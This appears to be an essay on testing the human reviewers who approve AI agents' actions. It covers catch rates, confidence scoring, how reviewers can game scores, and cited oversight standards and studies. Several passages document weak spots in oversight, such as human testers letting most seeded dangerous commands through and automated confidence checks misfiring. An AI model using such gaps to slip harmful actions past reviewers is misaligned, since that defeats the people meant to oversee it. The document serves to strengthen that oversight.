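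Those standards could give "effectively" a measurable meaning, because a system that follows a harmonised standard is presumed to comply with the Act. By October 2026 only one had appeared, on quality management. DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), the German standards body's edition of the European draft on human oversight, was open for public comment until October 7. Its published table of contents lists clauses on reaction time, overload, alert-triggered intervention and testing for automation bias (excessive reliance on AI output). No heading refers to reviewers' confidence in their own decisions. An international draft, DIN's *Information technology* (2025), would offer guidance on human oversight.

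In non-binding guidance, Spain's AI supervisory agency (AESIA, 2025) recommends a "forced error mode", in which the system makes deliberate mistakes to test its users' judgement and confidence. This is a kind of seeded test, though "confidence" here seems to mean trust in the AI.

*Beyond accuracy: what AI assurance needs to establish in public services* (Yorke, 2026) examined 37 UK and EU policy documents. Under these documents, organisations are expected to test AI systems and have people review outputs when the stakes are high, but important choices of measure and threshold are left to the organisations. In one UK framework's example, a system passes if reviewers judge more than 80% of sampled outputs acceptable. This threshold tests the AI but assumes the reviewers' judgement is sound, so any system would pass if its reviewers approved everything.

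Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025), in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, contrast two ways to check compliance. An auditor can use a checklist to confirm that overseers have been told about automation bias and that a stop button exists. In an empirical test, researchers record whether overseers monitoring the system for a set period detect bad outputs and override them correctly. This amounts to measuring the catch rate and the false rejection rate.

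The checklist takes few resources, but oversight that doesn't work can still pass it. The test needs people experienced in running such studies, and the organisation may have to repeat it whenever the system or the staff change. Langer and colleagues also warn that without testable standards, almost any arrangement could count as compliant.

### What confidence scores would add

An organisation that runs empirical tests of its reviewers already learns how many harmful actions they stop. Also asking reviewers how confident they are is worthwhile only if it improves decisions or gives earlier warning of problems.

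The most direct use of reviewers' confidence ratings is to choose which approvals a colleague should recheck. Suppose reviewers approve 1,000 actions a week, 10 of them harmful. Asking how sure they are takes five seconds per approval, or 83 minutes a week. A colleague then spends five minutes on each of the 50 least confident approvals. In the same total time, the colleague could have rechecked 67 approvals chosen at random, which would contain about 7% of the harmful ones on average. Asking about confidence is worth the time if the 50 least confident approvals contain a larger share than that. By chance alone, they would contain 5%. If they contain 40%, the colleague will see four harmful actions a week, compared with fewer than one from random rechecks.

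Some reviewers of AI agents might not be even slightly less confident when they are wrong. In Hossain and colleagues' experiment, confidence was almost no help in finding errors, and with Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' checklist, people were slightly more confident in their wrong approvals than in their right ones. An organisation should therefore collect confidence ratings for a trial period and stop if the least confident approvals contain no more errors than the rest.

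Confidence scores can also show which reviewers are overconfident. Two reviewers may each get 65% of their rejections right, but one reports being 70% sure and the other 98% sure. The first will probably ask a colleague about doubtful cases. The second will keep blocking useful work without asking anyone, and needs to see how those rejections turned out.

A change in reviewers' confidence can also be an early sign that they have stopped paying attention. Suppose a team approves 97% of actions in both March and June, but marks 8% of its approvals as doubtful in March and only 1% in June. If the agent and its tasks haven't changed, the team may have stopped looking closely or learned to recognise safe actions. The approval rate wouldn't reveal this change, but the drop in doubtful approvals would give the organisation a reason to run a seeded test.

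Sinha and Pandey propose a more ambitious use, giving each decision to whichever of the person or the model is better calibrated on it. They say this works only if both face the same decision and express confidence in some form, and the same evidence shows which of them was right. Agent review often lacks such evidence.

### Why the Brier score rewards honesty

A confidence score is of little use if reviewers can improve it by reporting numbers they don't believe. Suppose a reviewer thinks a decision has a chance q of being right and reports r. If the decision is right, the squared error is (1 − r)². If it is wrong, the squared error is r². The expected loss is:

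L(r) = q(1 − r)² + (1 − q)r²

Multiplying this out gives r² − 2qr + q, which is the same as:

L(r) = (r − q)² + q(1 − q)

The second term does not depend on what the reviewer reports. The first is a square, so it is never negative, and it is zero only when r = q. The reviewer therefore minimizes their expected loss by reporting what they believe. A reviewer who believes the probability is 80% has an expected loss of 0.160 if they report 80%, 0.196 if they report 99%, and 0.250 if they report 50%.

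Some similar scores don't have this property. If the organisation averaged the absolute difference between confidence and outcome instead of the squared difference, the expected loss would be q(1 − r) + (1 − q)r. When q is 0.8, the expected loss would be 0.32 for an honest report but only 0.20 for a report of 100%, so the score would reward reviewers for claiming certainty.

The proof assumes that reviewers want the best average score, but a bonus with a cut-off rewards them only for reaching the cut-off. Suppose a reviewer has an 80% chance of being right on each of 20 decisions and earns a bonus for a Brier score of 0.09 or lower. If they honestly report 80% each time, they need at least 19 right decisions and have a 7% chance of earning the bonus. If they report 90%, they need only 18 and have a 21% chance. A prize for the best scorer in a team can also encourage reviewers to exaggerate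 their confidence.

The penalty for a small exaggeration is also small. A reviewer who is 70% confident but reports 80% adds only 0.01 to their expected loss. If any report below 80% leads to a second review and a delay, many people would accept that penalty.

The Brier score barely penalises exaggeration near certainty. Reporting 99.9% instead of an honest 98% adds less than 0.0004 to the penalty on average, although it makes the stated chance of error 20 times smaller. The *logarithmic score*, which is −ln of the probability the reviewer gave to what actually happened, also rewards honest reports but penalises this exaggeration more heavily. Under the logarithmic score, the penalty for exaggerating from 98% to 99.9% is about one and a half times the penalty for exaggerating from 70% to 80%, compared with about one twenty-eighth under the Brier score. However, a single wrong answer at 100%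 confidence gives an infinite loss under the logarithmic score, so the form must not accept 100%.

The answer scale can also favour one decision over the other. Suppose an action has a 20% chance of being harmful, and reviewers must rate how likely their decision is to be right on a scale from 50% to 100%. A reviewer who approves the action and reports 80% has an expected loss of 0.16. A reviewer who rejects it, which is sensible if a miss would do serious harm, has only a 20% chance of being right but can't report less than 50%, so the expected loss is at least 0.25. If reviewers instead report the chance of harm, an honest answer has an expected loss of 0.16 whether they approve or reject.

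### Gaming, noise and blame

A reviewer who always reports the base rate is perfectly calibrated without catching anything, as Reviewer A was, and gets an excellent Brier score when harm is rare. A *skill score* corrects this impression by comparing the reviewer with that constant answer:

skill = 1 − reviewer's Brier score / Brier score from always stating the base rate

A reviewer who always states the base rate gets a skill score of zero. Reviewer A scores zero, B scores 0.35 and C scores 0.62. A reviewer with a high skill score can still have a low catch rate, because they can estimate the chance of harm well and approve the action anyway. The organisation therefore needs to measure the catch rate too.

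Unverified rejections are harder to deal with. Suppose a reviewer sees 80 actions with a 1% chance of harm and 20 with a 30% chance, and the organisation can score only the approved ones. If the reviewer approves all 100 and states the chances honestly, the average loss will be about 0.05. Rejecting the 20 doubtful actions reduces it to about 0.01, even though 14 of them were probably acceptable. If the organisation learns about rejections only when users complain, wrong rejections are over-represented among the scored ones, which can give reviewers a reason to approve instead.

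To avoid both problems, the organisation can score calibration only on seeded tests and on random samples of approvals and rejections that an expert has rechecked. If it can't do this, it can still use reviewers' stated confidence to choose which approvals to recheck, but it shouldn't reward reviewers for their calibration scores.

Asking reviewers for their confidence also takes time. At five seconds per action, a reviewer with 200 flags in a shift would spend about 17 minutes on the question. The software could ask about a random tenth of decisions to measure calibration, but it must ask about every approval to find the most doubtful ones.

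Reviewers may come to click "95% sure" without thinking, just as they can approve actions without reading them. This would show in the data, because constant or random confidence ratings are no higher on average for right decisions than for wrong ones. However, detecting the problem would not make the ratings useful again.

Individual scores are also noisy when harm is rare. Suppose each of 20 reviewers sees five harmful actions a month and has a true catch rate of 60%. In a typical month, one or two of them will catch at most one of their five by chance, and one or two others will catch all five. A manager might retrain the first group and promote the second, although all 20 are equally good. The team sees 100 harmful actions a month, enough to measure its catch rate to within about 10 percentage points. But one very poor reviewer may not be visible in team figures, so the organisation should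 also combine several months of each person's results before judging them.

The most serious objection is that reviewers could be unfairly blamed for the confidence they report. Suppose a reviewer has two minutes to judge a command that takes ten to understand, approves it and deletes a customer's data. The reviewer will look reckless if they recorded 99% confidence, and will seem to have knowingly taken a risk if they recorded 60%. Neither figure shows that the workload made a proper check impossible. Reviewers who expect this treatment will report whichever number seems safest, making the data useless for measuring calibration.

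Scores are fairer when reviewers have the time and authority to act on their doubts. The EDPS checklist includes a maximum workload per shift, power to halt the whole system without reprisal, and an analysis of the underlying causes after a failure. An organisation without these protections should add them before it scores reviewers.

Sinha and Pandey propose using calibration to allocate work rather than to evaluate or punish individuals. They also tried to estimate how much each bookkeeper's work on a client's accounts contributed to the company's AI model, which was trained on that work. In a sample of 120 bookkeeper-client pairs, the estimates were related to the number of entries labelled but not to any measure of quality. The model learned from a majority vote, so removing one person rarely changed the result. In agent review, however, one person's approval can release a harmful action.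 This makes the individual's effect easier to see, but it also makes it easier to blame that person for a badly designed process.

### Whether training can improve calibration

Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980), in *Training for calibration*, found that feedback can quickly improve people's probability judgements. Participants made 200 judgements in each of 11 sessions and received detailed feedback after each session. They improved considerably, almost entirely after the first round of feedback. A second experiment with three sessions gave similar results. The skill carried over modestly to some related tasks and not at all to two others, so practice on general questions might not help someone who reviews database commands.

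In *Domain-general enhancements of metacognitive ability through adaptive training*, Carpenter and colleagues (2019) gave 29 people feedback on their confidence and 32 people feedback only on their decisions over eight sessions of a visual task. Confidence came to match accuracy better in the group that received confidence feedback, and this improvement carried over to a memory task.

A later replication by Rouy and colleagues (2022), *Metacognitive improvement*, casts doubt on that result. They pointed out that participants in the original experiment earned no reward for their confidence judgements in the first session, and that the later rewards did not fit the instructions for the confidence scale. People could therefore have seemed to improve because the incentives had changed. When they corrected both problems, Rouy and colleagues found moderate evidence that the training had no effect.

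The two lines of work concern different skills. Lichtenstein and Fischhoff mainly showed that people can learn to use the probability scale, for instance by saying 80% where they used to say 95%. The replication concerned how well confidence separates right decisions from wrong ones, which seems harder to teach. In the blood-cell experiment, people similarly became less overconfident without clearly getting better at recognising their errors. Training may therefore help an organisation that sends every decision below a fixed confidence level for a second opinion, but it may not improve a ranking of decisions from most to least doubtful.

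Ordinary experience seems unlikely to replace training, because reviewers rarely find out whether they were right. Seeded tests and expert re-review could provide that feedback, but telling people the result after every decision can make them miss rare problems more often. A monthly summary is probably safer. It might show, for example, that a reviewer was at least 90% sure of 40 rejections and right about 26 of them. Nobody seems to have tested such summaries on people who approve AI agents' actions.

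### Automating routine prompts instead

An organisation could also stop asking people about routine actions. In Anthropic's seeded test, an automated classifier blocked 89% of the dangerous commands, while human testers rejected 13.6%. Better use of the testers' confidence would probably not have closed that gap. If the testers had doubted 40% of the dangerous commands they approved, and a colleague had caught 80% of those, the total rejected would have risen to about 41%.

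Automated checks have calibration problems of their own. Yorke had GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, sort 1,200 parliamentary questions by topic, and sent any answer scoring below 0.99 to a person. Across eight reasonable set-ups of the task, this same rule flagged between 0.9% and 41.0% of answers. In the set-up that flagged 0.9%, the model reasoned before answering, and almost every answer scored close to 1, including answers that disagreed with the human label. The software may have read the score before the model had reached its answer, but an organisation could easily make the same mistake.

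If people had reviewed only the 20% of bookkeeping entries that Sinha and Pandey's program picked as most in need of review, they would have missed 29.1% of the entries that bookkeepers had corrected. If the 20% had been chosen by the original model's own confidence, they would have missed 36.3%.

Automated checks may also make people overconfident. Dhanorkar and colleagues found that some developers treat passing tests as a guarantee that an agent's code is correct, although a test can detect only the faults it covers.

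Most organisations should automate routine prompts before they score reviewers, because automation prevents more harm and gives reviewers more time for each remaining case. It also makes asking for confidence less of a burden, since reviewers see fewer actions and those they see are more likely to be doubtful. However, the scores will take longer to become reliable. A reviewer who sees 20 actions a week, 30% of them harmful, needs 16 weeks to see 96 harmful ones. A new filter also changes the base rate and difficulty of the queue, so the organisation should not compare a reviewer's scores from before and after the change.

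### Four measures and how to use them

A workable set of measures starts with decisions and adds confidence only if there is enough data:

| Measure | Data needed | Use for teams | Use for individuals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catch rate | About 100 harmful cases with known answers, for a margin of 10 points | Main measure of whether review prevents harm | Retraining, after about 200 cases |
| False rejection rate | Acceptable seeded tests, or expert re-review of approvals and rejections | Always report beside the catch rate | Discussion of the cases the reviewer wrongly blocked |
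| Confidence discrimination | Stated chance of harm and about 50 wrong decisions | Decide whether confidence can select cases for a second review | Rarely reliable enough |
| Calibration by decision type | Stated chance of harm and known answers, with approvals and rejections kept separate | Set the confidence level that triggers a second review | Private feedback |

The figure of 200 cases comes from Buser and colleagues' study of airport screeners, and reviewers of AI actions may need more or fewer. With 50 wrong decisions and many right ones, a standard approximation gives a margin of error of about 0.08 around an AUROC2 of 0.70. That is precise enough to show that confidence separates right decisions from wrong ones better than chance, but not to compare two similar teams.

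Checking calibration at 99% confidence takes about 1,500 approvals with known answers. A team may be able to collect that many, but an individual reviewer usually can't.

An organisation should report the four measures separately, because in a combined index good calibration could offset a poor catch rate. It should also report the base rate, the number of cases and the average time per review, so that readers can see when a lower score reflects a harder queue or a heavier workload. The Brier score is useful for training but a poor headline figure, because it mixes accuracy with calibration.

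A small organisation with two reviewers and a few hundred flags a month will rarely have enough errors to measure confidence discrimination or calibration. It can still seed 50 harmful test actions among the flags over a year, enough to estimate the pair's catch rate to within about 14 percentage points, and some acceptable ones to detect false rejections. It can also add an "unsure" button that holds the action and sends it to the other reviewer, provided nobody counts how often each person presses it.
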